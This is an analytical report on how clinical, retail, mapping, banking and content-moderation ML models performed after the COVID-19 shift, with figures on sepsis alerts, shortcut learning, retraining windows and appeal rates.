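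Epic had reported a much better AUC of 76 to 83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. Part of the difference lies in how each side decided who had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which Michigan's researchers considered imprecise. Billing codes can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to patients. Finlayson and colleagues report in their letter's supplement that when the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell.

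A later test by Michigan researchers suggests that even the AUC of 63 overstates how well the original model predicted sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. When the researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

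So the pandemic was not the only cause of the false alarms. It probably made an existing problem intolerable by adding alerts when nurses had less time to deal with them.

The same pre-pandemic data give a rough idea of what Michigan lost by switching the alerts off. Over about 46 weeks, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four a week. These were the patients an alert was most likely to help. The model also set off false alarms in about 134 stays a week. At those rates, a pause would spare nurses more than 30 false alarms for every potentially useful warning lost. The ratio may have been quite different in April 2020, but the pause looks reasonable even without an accuracy test.

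Finlayson and colleagues list temporarily deactivating a model and retraining it as possible responses to a new disease, and advise hospitals to choose based on the cause of the problem. They also want hospitals to monitor performance and give staff an easy way to report concerns. At Michigan, the nurses' reports led to the pause. A daily count of alerts, which requires no new labels, could also have provided a warning. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 15% by the second week after the first case. But neither staff reports nor alert counts would reveal that a model had started to miss more cases, because it would only produce fewer alerts.

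Researchers eventually measured the original model's accuracy on pandemic patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. It came out in 2023, about three years after Michigan's pause, and examined why the model worked better at some hospitals than at others. The data start only about two months before the first wave, which is too late to give a good baseline for how much the pandemic reduced accuracy.

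### What Epic changed

Epic began developing a new sepsis model in February 2021, ten months after Michigan's pause and four months before the critical study of the old model appeared. It released the new model to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, or in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Both dates are more than two years after the pause. Epic told Becker's that it had wanted to improve the software, and did not present the new version as a response to COVID-19.

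The original model was a fixed formula with the same weights at every hospital. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. These changes address several of the earlier criticisms, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original, while 95 were using version 2.

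Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. All four had trained it on local data first. The researchers chose a threshold for each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
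|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 beat the original at every site. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 65 to 84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the right threshold differed so much between sites that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases there, and probably far fewer.

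The results also leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis during that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Among the remaining patients, Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis.

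This study also shows that Michigan eventually turned the old alerts back on. All four health systems used the original model for alerts until they installed version 2, which Michigan did in November 2024. Wong and colleagues do not say when the alerts resumed, or whether anyone retested the model first.

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to doctors. They tested the scores from 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 94 under the definition American hospitals use for quality reports, 89 under Sepsis-3 and 85 under a definition for public health surveillance. Published accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing which definition each one used.

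With a threshold of 9 and the Sepsis-3 definition, version 2 caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. About 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Before the pandemic, the original model flagged a similar share of patients at Michigan, and a similar share of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 33% of cases. The comparison is rough because the patients and definitions differed, but the improvement is large. Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC stayed at 89 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but fell to 75 when they used only scores from before the first lactic acid test.

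The alerts look less useful in a smaller study. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first used a common method that gives each stay a single score, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 86, with about six false alerts for every correct one.

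They then checked the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In this test, the AUC was 62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, which many hospitals do to reduce the burden, lowered the AUC to 53. Local training would probably help, since Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 75 to 85 in a similar hourly test with a 12-hour window. Still, a hospital that read only the first result would expect far fewer false alarms than its nurses would get.

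Tuttle and colleagues also found that version 2 caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so the 35% figure could easily be off by 10 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

All these patients came to hospital between August 2023 and March 2025, when no new epidemic was changing who was on the wards. Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy weekly and found no decline over their study period. That is reassuring about ordinary drift, but version 2 has not yet been tested on a shift like the one in April 2020.

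### The Deterioration Index

While Michigan was switching off Epic's sepsis alerts, other hospitals were turning to Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient will soon need intensive care or resuscitation, or will die. It combines age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments into a score from 0 to 100. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues) reports that Epic built the model with data from 2012 to 2016, which included no COVID-19 patients.

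In April 2020, dozens of hospitals were using the index to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill, although many were still struggling to check whether it worked. Doctors said they could not wait for validation that might take months or years, according to KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*. The Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reported that 12 of the 26 hospitals that replied to a reporters' survey had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response.

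Epic encouraged this use. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* quotes a doctor who said of the index, "This is helping save lives." On 18 May, Epic (2020) announced that 21 organizations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients. The company had not changed the model but had released an update to help hospitals measure its performance on these patients.

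Epic's announcement included two results from Parkview Health, a hospital group. Three quarters of the patients with a score in the middle range later went to intensive care, which suggests that the score understated their risk. In more than 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours earlier, so it had given no such warning in up to 60% of them. The announcement did not include the number of false alarms.

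Singh and colleagues independently tested the index on 392 COVID-19 patients admitted to Michigan's ordinary wards between 9 March and 20 May 2020. Of these, 103 (26%) went on to need intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index's AUC was 79 (95% interval 74 to 84).

At a threshold of 68.8, the index flagged 14% of the patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, typically about a day after the first warning. A high score was therefore worth taking seriously, but the threshold caught only 39% of the 103 patients who deteriorated. Among patients who had spent 48 hours in hospital without deteriorating, 90% of those whose score had never exceeded 37.9 did not deteriorate later. If a hospital had used that cut-off to free up beds, about one in ten of the patients it moved would later have become critically ill.

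The index may have performed better than the sepsis model during the pandemic because its task changed less. Falling oxygen levels are a bad sign in both COVID-19 and ordinary pneumonia, whereas a sepsis alarm has to distinguish one cause of fever from others. But nobody had independently tested the index before the pandemic, so an AUC of 79 does not show whether its performance had improved or worsened.

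Independent evidence on accuracy came quickly. A first version of Michigan's analysis, with 174 patients and an AUC of 76, was available in late April 2020, less than two months after the first patients in the study entered hospital. Hospitals could check accuracy this soon because most COVID-19 patients who deteriorated did so within days, which provided recent outcomes to compare with the predictions.

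Evidence on differences between groups came later, in the full journal article of July 2021, which reported that predictions did not differ by race or sex. But only 103 patients in the study deteriorated, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) later tested the index on 13,737 patients in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* and found that it performed worse for people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Their patients did not all have COVID-19, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the larger study suggests that a few hundred patients were too few to rule out unequal errors.

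### Chest-scan models that learn the hospital

Developers also built new models to recognize COVID-19 in chest scans. The University of Minnesota and Epic, for example, created one that checked an X-ray within seconds, though the US Food and Drug Administration had not yet approved it when Smithsonian Magazine's *How doctors are using artificial intelligence* described it. A new model has an advantage over an old one because its training data include the new disease, but it can also learn irrelevant patterns from those data.

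An image model trained to detect an infection learns whatever features best separate scans of infected patients from scans of uninfected ones. If most infected patients come from one hospital and most uninfected patients from another, the easiest difference to learn may be the scanner brand or how technicians position patients. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A new epidemic makes it more likely because the first scans of infected patients come from the few places with an outbreak, while developers can take scans of other patients from older collections.

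Suppose developers collect 2,000 scans from two hospitals:

| | Scans with COVID-19 | Scans without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

A program that recognizes only the hospital, labeling every scan from A as infected and every scan from B as healthy, is right on 1,800 of 2,000 scans, or 90%. If the developers hold back a random fifth of the scans for testing, the program will again score about 90%, because the test set will have roughly the same mix. Collecting ten times as many scans from A and B would not expose the problem either.

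Testing each hospital separately would expose the flaw. At A, the program wrongly labels all 100 uninfected patients as infected, and at B it misses all 100 infected ones. At a third hospital with the same scanners as A, it would label everyone as infected, so if 5% of the patients there had COVID-19, 95% of its positive results would be wrong. If B bought scanners of A's type, the program could suddenly start labeling every patient there as infected.

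Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that was trained to predict hip fractures from X-ray images alone. It learned to detect the scanner's brand and model and the date of the X-ray, and relied heavily on them for its predictions. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared patients whose scanners and other circumstances matched. Another team trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals with different pneumonia rates. Those models failed to generalize to outside hospitals with different rates, so combining data from several sites was not enough to solve the problem.

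A commercial program for detecting skin cancer classified the same moles before and after doctors marked them with a surgical pen. Its specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly identified as harmless) differed by up to 40% with and without the marks. Doctors mark suspicious moles more often than harmless ones, so a model can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer.

Models that use medical records can take similar shortcuts. In one analysis that Finlayson and colleagues cite, when a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more useful for prediction than the test's result for up to 86% of tests. An order at an unusual time often means somebody is worried about the patient. If a hospital starts ordering the same set of tests for every patient with a new disease, those orders no longer reflect worry about a particular patient, but the model may still raise the patients' risk scores.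 This would be another way for a pandemic to produce extra sepsis alerts, though no published evidence shows that it happened at Michigan in April 2020.

A high score on scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data is weak evidence that a new chest-scan model works. A test at another hospital is much more informative, especially if it compares infected and uninfected patients scanned on the same machine. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently at each new site before doctors see its output.

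### When retraining a sepsis model helps

Hospitals that want to keep using a model after a shift can retrain it on recent patients. Researchers simulated this for sepsis prediction with records of 112,972 stays at four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022. They trained one model on the earlier patients and left it unchanged. They retrained another on all the old and new data each time a new batch of patients arrived, then compared the two on the following batch. Both models used decision trees, as version 2 of Epic's model does.

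| Change | Patients in each new batch | Final AUC, unchanged model | Final AUC, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, from July 2020 | 6,000 | 81.1 | 86.8 |
| Gradual changes in patients, from January 2021 | 4,000 | 85.3 | 87.4 |
| New definition of sepsis, with all old cases relabelled | 4,000 | 85.2 | 87.7 |

Retraining helped most in the pandemic scenario, where the retrained model outperformed the unchanged one at every step, by a margin that tended to grow. The benefit was smaller from January 2021, probably because the unchanged model's training data already included patients admitted in 2020.

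A hospital that automatically retrains its sepsis model after the definition of sepsis changes could make the model worse. The researchers switched from an older definition to Sepsis-3, which Epic later adopted. When they added new cases under the new definition but kept the old labels for earlier patients, the retrained model was worse than the unchanged one at most steps. It improved only when they relabelled all the earlier patients.

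The method of retraining also mattered. The researchers also tested a neural network, retraining only its final layers on only the newest batch of patients. The results were mixed, and in the January 2021 test the retrained network had a lower AUC than the unchanged one.

The researchers concluded that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, is probably enough for sepsis models. Their evidence for that interval is thin because they tried only one batch size in each scenario. They also measured accuracy only for all patients together, so the simulation does not show whether retraining helped some groups less than others.

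The pandemic scenario also began too late to cover a case like Michigan's. The researchers started it in July 2020 because an earlier date would have left too little training data. As a result, even the unchanged model had learned from first-wave patients. Collecting a batch of 6,000 patients for retraining then took about two months. Michigan's nurses had more alerts than they could handle within four weeks, well before a hospital on that schedule would have had its first retrained model.

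## Lockdown behaviour: travel times, shopping and bank models

A hospital may wait days to find out whether a sepsis alert was right. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, finds out within hours whether a product was in stock, because the worker in the store marks it as found or not found. Google can time a trip as soon as the driver arrives. Both companies therefore had plenty of new labels soon after the lockdowns of March 2020, and their main decision was how much of their older data to keep. Banks had a harder problem, since a borrower can take years to default.

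### Instacart's stock predictions

Instacart uses a model to predict whether each item will be on the shelf at a particular store. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that the company's accuracy metric for these predictions fell from 93% to 61% as customers began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitizer and eggs in mid-March 2020.

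Instacart's engineers cut the model's training data from several weeks to ten days at most. They also updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. By 9 June, the metric had recovered to about 85%, regaining 24 of the 32 percentage points it had lost. The error rate was still 15%, about twice the 7% from before the pandemic.

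The shorter window may not explain all of the improvement. Vanian describes the metric partly as a measure of how many items workers found, and that number would rise as stores restocked, even if the model didn't change. The metric also depends on which items customers can see. In a later blog post, Instacart explains that it decides which items to offer using thresholds on the predicted chance of finding them. With a stricter threshold, workers find more of what customers order, but customers no longer see some products that are in stock. The 85% is also a company-wide figure, so predictions could still have been poor for some stores or products.

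### How a rolling window works

A rolling window is a rule for choosing training data by age. With a 21-day window, developers train the model on the latest 21 days. The next day they add the newest day, drop the oldest and train again. If behaviour changes overnight and every day supplies the same number of examples, the share of the window that reflects the new behaviour is

d / W

where d is the number of days since the shift and W is the length of the window in days. Once d reaches W, the share stays at 100%. Fourteen days after a shift, new data fill 67% of a 21-day window (14/21) but only 4% of a one-year window (14/365).

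The amount of data per day can change too. In *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, Instacart reported a 500% increase in orders over the previous year. If each new day produced six times as many examples as an old one, two weeks of new data would make up 92% of a 21-day window and 19% of a one-year window. If each new day produced half as many, as might happen on empty roads, the shares would be 50% and 2%.

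Discarding old data has a cost. Suppose workers look for a certain product at one store twice a day and find it 90% of the time, until panic buying cuts the rate to 60%. A very simple model predicts the average rate in its window:

| Window | New data on day 14 | Searches in the window | Standard error before the shift | Average prediction on day 14 (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100% | 20 | 6.7 points | 60% |
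| 21 days | 67% | 42 | 4.6 points | 70% |
| 17 weeks | 12% | 238 | 1.9 points | 86% |
| 1 year | 4% | 730 | 1.1 points | 89% |

The one-year window gives the best estimate before the shift and the worst two weeks after it. By then the ten-day window is right on average, but it contains only 20 searches, so its prediction could easily be 11 points too high or too low. A real model can reduce this noise by learning from similar products and stores, but its developers still have to choose how far back its data should go. Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine-learning director, described this to Vanian as a trade-off between the volume of data and its "freshness".

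Short windows also lose seasonal patterns. A ten-day window includes each day of the week only once or twice, and a 21-day window that ends in early December contains no Christmas week. A brief disruption can also take up much of a short window. In early June, protests over the killing of George Floyd affected which stores were open and what they had in stock, and those days would have made up a large part of Instacart's training data.

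### Google Maps and the last two to four weeks

Google predicts travel times by combining live speeds with historical patterns for each road. Lau (2020) wrote in *Google Maps 101*, a company blog post of 3 September, that worldwide traffic had fallen by up to 50% when lockdowns started, and that Google had "recently" changed its models to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over older ones. Lau did not date the change, so Google could have taken up to about six months to adapt its models.

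Live speeds alone would not have solved the problem, because they describe current traffic and a driver may need a prediction for an hour from now. In *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021) compared live speeds with historical averages on stretches of road about two kilometres long in New York, using data from January 2020. For cars setting out immediately, the typical error was 42 seconds with live speeds and 48 with historical averages. For predictions an hour ahead, it was 70 seconds with live speeds and 52 with historical averages. Outdated historical data would therefore harm predictions most for the later parts of a long trip.

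The historical averages in that research covered 17 weeks and were specific to the hour and the day of the week, so an estimate for Monday at 8 a.m. drew on 17 Mondays. With a window of two to four weeks, it would draw on only two to four Mondays, and one public holiday could distort it badly. Google reduced this risk by giving older data less weight instead of deleting them. The older data were also worth keeping because places were reopening at different times, and pre-pandemic patterns could become useful again when commuters returned.

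### Why a test on past data misses the shift

Developers often test a model on a random sample of the data they already have. If those data cover the past year, then two weeks after a shift 96% of the test cases still show the old behaviour, so the test has the same weakness as a one-year training window.

Suppose a model is right 93% of the time on old behaviour and 61% of the time on new behaviour, to borrow Instacart's figures. Its score on the test would be

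0.96 × 93% + 0.04 × 61% ≈ 92%

The developers would see a drop of about one point while customers experienced a drop of 32.

Such a test can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. A replacement that gets 80% on old behaviour and 85% on new behaviour will score about 80% on the test. They would reject it, although it would serve current customers far better.

Testing a model on data from after its training period avoids this. Developers could train a model on data up to the tenth day after the shift and test it on days 11 to 14. The result would be noisier, because four days supply few cases, and it could be out of date within weeks if the rules changed again, but it would measure the model only on the new behaviour.

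### Which dates and places the accuracy claims cover

Lau's post also claimed that Google's predictions had been "consistently accurate for over 97% of trips", but did not define an accurate prediction. It gave no dates or places for the figure, so readers cannot tell whether it covers the lockdowns, even though the post appeared in the middle of the pandemic.

On the same day, Lange and Perez (2020), in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks*, announced a new travel-time model from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. They reported that it had improved accuracy in places including Berlin and Jakarta, with the largest gains in Taichung (51%), Sydney (43%) and Osaka (37%).

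These percentages make the improvement seem larger than it was. According to Derrow-Pinion and colleagues, who developed the model, they measure the relative fall in the number of trips whose error exceeds some threshold. If 3% of a city's trips had been over the threshold, a 50% improvement would reduce this to 1.5%, raising the share of accurate predictions from 97% to 98.5%. The percentages also compare the new model with Google's previous system. In a live test, the new model's typical error was less than 1% below that of a simpler neural network.

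| Claim | Places | Dates of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Google: accurate for over 97% of trips | Not given | Not given (published September 2020) |
| DeepMind: up to 50% better | Selected cities worldwide | Not given (published September 2020) |
| Google: live test of the new model | New York, Los Angeles, Tokyo, Singapore | 15–22 January 2021 |
| Instacart: 93%, then 61%, then 85% | All stores together, as far as Vanian's account shows | Before mid-March, spring and early June 2020 |

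Derrow-Pinion and colleagues wanted to measure performance under regular conditions, so they tried to choose cities where the pandemic had changed traffic least. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but it means the only dated tests of Google's new model come from before the lockdowns or from places the researchers expected to be close to normal. These tests don't show how accurate Google Maps was in April 2020, or how much the shorter history helped. Instacart's figures are less precisely defined, but they include one value each from before the shift, the worst period and the partial recovery.

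### Overriding the model by hand

Shopping habits changed faster than many companies could retrain their models. In late February 2020, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week to fill the top ten Amazon searches in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. Fortune reported in April 2020 that some companies that detect card fraud, such as Feedzai, retrained their models on new data. Others kept their models and changed how people used the output.

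FICO, an American credit-scoring company, sells fraud-detection software that 9,000 financial institutions use for about 2 billion cards. The software scores each purchase from 1 to 999, with higher scores meaning a greater risk of fraud. Online purchases had historically involved more fraud, so scores rose when honest customers moved online. In Reuters' *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* (October 2022), FICO's chief analytics officer, Scott Zoldi, said that habits had been changing too fast to rewrite the software. FICO instead advised American clients to review and reject only purchases that scored above 900, up from 850. Zoldi said this spared them from reviewing 67% of the legitimate purchases above the old threshold.

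He added that in the first six months of the pandemic, clients detected 25% more fraud in the United States than FICO would have expected, and 60% more in the United Kingdom. The basis for that expectation is unclear. A higher threshold flags fewer purchases, so it cannot catch more fraud by itself, although investigators with fewer false alarms may get through more of the real cases. The UK figure is even harder to interpret, since Zoldi described the new threshold as advice to American clients. A safety evaluation would also need to measure how much fraud scored between 850 and 900 and went through without review under the new threshold.

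American Express was about to release a new fraud model, which it had planned to finish in March 2020, when the lockdowns began. Many of the assumptions its developers had drawn from earlier spending no longer held, so they decided to overhaul it. In the meantime, staff overrode the existing system for certain types of purchases that it would probably have flagged, according to Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021). The overhaul was slow, partly because cloud computing capacity was scarce and a single test of a new idea could take up to a month.

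The new model went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021, about ten months after the planned date. Managers monitored complaints and found no crisis, but complaints are a less reliable sign of missed fraud than of wrongly declined purchases. The overrides could also have let some fraud through. For example, if staff exempted unusually large supermarket purchases, a thief could have made one with a stolen card.

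Overrides were easiest where people already checked every decision. At the clothing company Stitch Fix, algorithms recommend items to human stylists, who choose what to send. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that sales of leggings and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter, and that the stylists compensated for recommendations that had not yet adjusted. Instacart adjusts its thresholds while its models adapt, and can set them separately by retailer, location and product category. Such changes need testing as much as a retrained model does.

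### What UK banks reported

A short window of recent data does little to help a bank predict whether borrowers will repay, because hardly any loan made in the last 21 days has had time to default. Lockdown policies also made repayment records harder to interpret. Lenders let many people postpone mortgage payments, so the records may not show which of them were in financial trouble.

The property company Zillow had a similar problem with house prices, because it could check a forecast only when it resold the home. In November 2021 it wrote off $304 million on homes it had overpaid for. According to Reuters, Zillow said its AI could not keep up with rapid swings in the market.

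In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the answers from 26 banks, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35%, or about nine banks, said their models performed worse. Bholat and colleagues wrote that this was probably because large economic changes, such as rising unemployment, had forced banks to recalibrate both machine-learning and traditional models.

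The 35% is a share of banks, so it doesn't show how many models got worse or by how much. Banks rated the effect from large negative to large positive, and a rating could have referred to one minor model or to a bank's main credit system. Some banks may also have had problems they did not report. The questions came through their own supervisors, which gave them a reason to be discreet, and a bank that had not checked its models would not have known about any problems.

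### Continuous monitoring and the later surveys

In February 2021, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* argued that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation than static methods provide. In static validation, a bank tests a model on a fixed set of past data, usually before using it. With continuous monitoring, the bank keeps comparing new inputs with old ones and checks predictions against outcomes as they arrive.

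FICO's experience supports the Bank's argument. Its analysts learned of the surge in online purchases from automatic alerts, early enough to change the threshold, whereas a test on past data would have shown little wrong. Monitoring can show a lender immediately that its applicants have changed, and soon afterwards that more people are missing their first payments, but the lender still has to wait to learn how many will default.

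The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed financial firms several times, separately from the binding rules that supervisors set for bank models. Monitoring was common even before the pandemic. In the 2019 survey, *Machine learning in UK financial services*, firms reported validating their models before and after deployment, most often by monitoring outcomes and testing against benchmarks. In the 2022 survey, which has the same title, firms stressed the need for continuous reviews to keep results accurate and fair. The consultancy AlixPartners, apparently drawing on the same 2022 survey, reports that 81% of firms monitor outcomes and use related checks.

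The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Among firms that used AI, 88% monitored accuracy or similar measures and 72% monitored robustness and stability. These figures don't show how often a firm checks each model, whether it looks at errors for separate groups of customers, or whether a bad result leads to a new test.

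Surveys of other organizations are less encouraging. According to Reuters, FICO and the consultancy McKinsey each found in 2021 that most organizations they surveyed did not regularly monitor AI systems after launch. Banks may be more careful because regulators supervise them, but the UK surveys also rely on firms' descriptions of their own work.

Regulators published the fourth survey on 26 October 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). About 100 firms completed it. They bought 53% of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% reported a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. After a sudden shift, a bank in that position would first have to ask its supplier which customers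 and months the tests covered.

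## Content moderation after human reviewers were sent home

A social media company needs someone to judge whether a post breaks its rules, because no later event reveals the answer the way repayment does for a loan. Before the pandemic, thousands of human reviewers made those judgments for YouTube and Facebook. When both companies sent reviewers home in March 2020, they lost much of their supply of fresh labels.

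### How flagging and review normally work

Moderation usually starts with a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, which flags suspicious posts and sends them to a reviewer. The reviewer's decision settles the case, shows whether the flag was right, and becomes a training example for the classifier. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company's reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

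A classifier that is often wrong can still be useful for flagging videos if people review what it flags. Suppose 60 of every 100 flagged videos break the rules. Reviewers remove those 60 and leave the other 40 up. If the company lets the classifier delete everything it flags, the 40 harmless videos are deleted too, even though neither the classifier nor the videos have changed. The larger change in March 2020 was the software's greater authority to remove videos, though people also started posting about new subjects.

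Reuters' *Facebook to send content review contract workers home amid virus concerns* (2020) reported on 17 March that Facebook would send home all its contract reviewers. According to the NZ Herald, the company considered much of the work too sensitive to do from home, partly because it involved private accounts. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned that the company might be "a little less effective" for a while. The same month, YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review, including some that might not break any rules.

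### YouTube's choice to remove too much

YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos, including some harmless ones, and said so publicly. The alternative was to limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included innocent ones of dares and challenges.

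YouTube's choice resembles lowering a face-recognition system's threshold, which lets in more genuine users but also more impostors. It is defensible if leaving an extremist video online does much more harm than removing a harmless one. But YouTube did not publish how many harmless videos it removed for each additional harmful one.

The removal counts below come from Tubefilter (2020), and the appeal figures come from YouTube's enforcement reports. The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them.

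| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored on appeal | About 42,000 | About 163,000 |
| Restored per 1,000 removed | 7 | 14 |

### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

Creators appealed fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals, so the table does not show that half of all removals were wrong. The rest could have been mostly right or mostly wrong. Each row below fits YouTube's figures for April to June equally well, assuming that appeals succeed only when the removal was a mistake.

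| Share of all removals that were wrong | Videos wrongly removed | Share of wrong removals that creators appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 228,000 | 71% |
| 10% | 1.14 million | 14% |
| 50% | 5.7 million | 3% |

The people who appeal are not a random sample, because somebody who earns a living from videos has more reason to contest a removal than a spammer with a thousand accounts. YouTube had also mostly stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos it removed without human review, which gave creators less reason to appeal mistaken removals.

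Later figures from Facebook show how few errors appeals can catch. According to the *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) by Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, Facebook users appealed 21,600 spam removals in the last quarter of 2021. Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of content it had removed as spam, so it must have found nearly all of those mistakes in some other way. Meta warns readers not to treat the number of appeals as a sign of accuracy. Google (2022), which owns YouTube, is less cautious and says appeals help it understand how accurate its systems are.

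Appeals provide some evidence about the change. Creators appealed a similar share of removals in both quarters, but YouTube restored twice as many videos per 1,000 removed. The most likely explanation is that more removals were wrong, as YouTube had predicted. But YouTube had also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have affected the outcomes. Appeals also cannot reveal harmful videos that the software missed.

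### Facebook's removals rose and fell

Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reported that some of Facebook's numbers for the same quarter rose while others fell. An "action" usually means removing a post or covering it with a warning.

| Actions taken | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
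| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, attributed the increase in hate speech removals to better software that covered more languages. Facebook relied heavily on people to review suicide and self-injury content, and Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, blamed the decline in that category on the shortage of reviewers. The shortage is a plausible cause, but the pandemic may not explain the whole decline. Facebook's count for the category had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers were at work for most of that quarter.

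Counts of actions also don't measure how much harmful content people still saw. Facebook measures this with prevalence, the estimated share of all views that were of violating content. To estimate it, reviewers decide whether each view in a sample showed content that broke the rules. Facebook counts views rather than posts because a post does harm by being seen, and a few posts get most of the views (Facebook, 2019).

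Measuring prevalence takes a lot of human work. If 0.05% of views are of violating content, a random sample of 100,000 views will include only about 50 violations, and the 95% interval will run from roughly 0.036% to 0.064%. Meta has at least two people label every sampled view, so the estimate would take at least 200,000 judgments. Sampling more heavily from risky content can reduce that number, but people still have to do the labelling.

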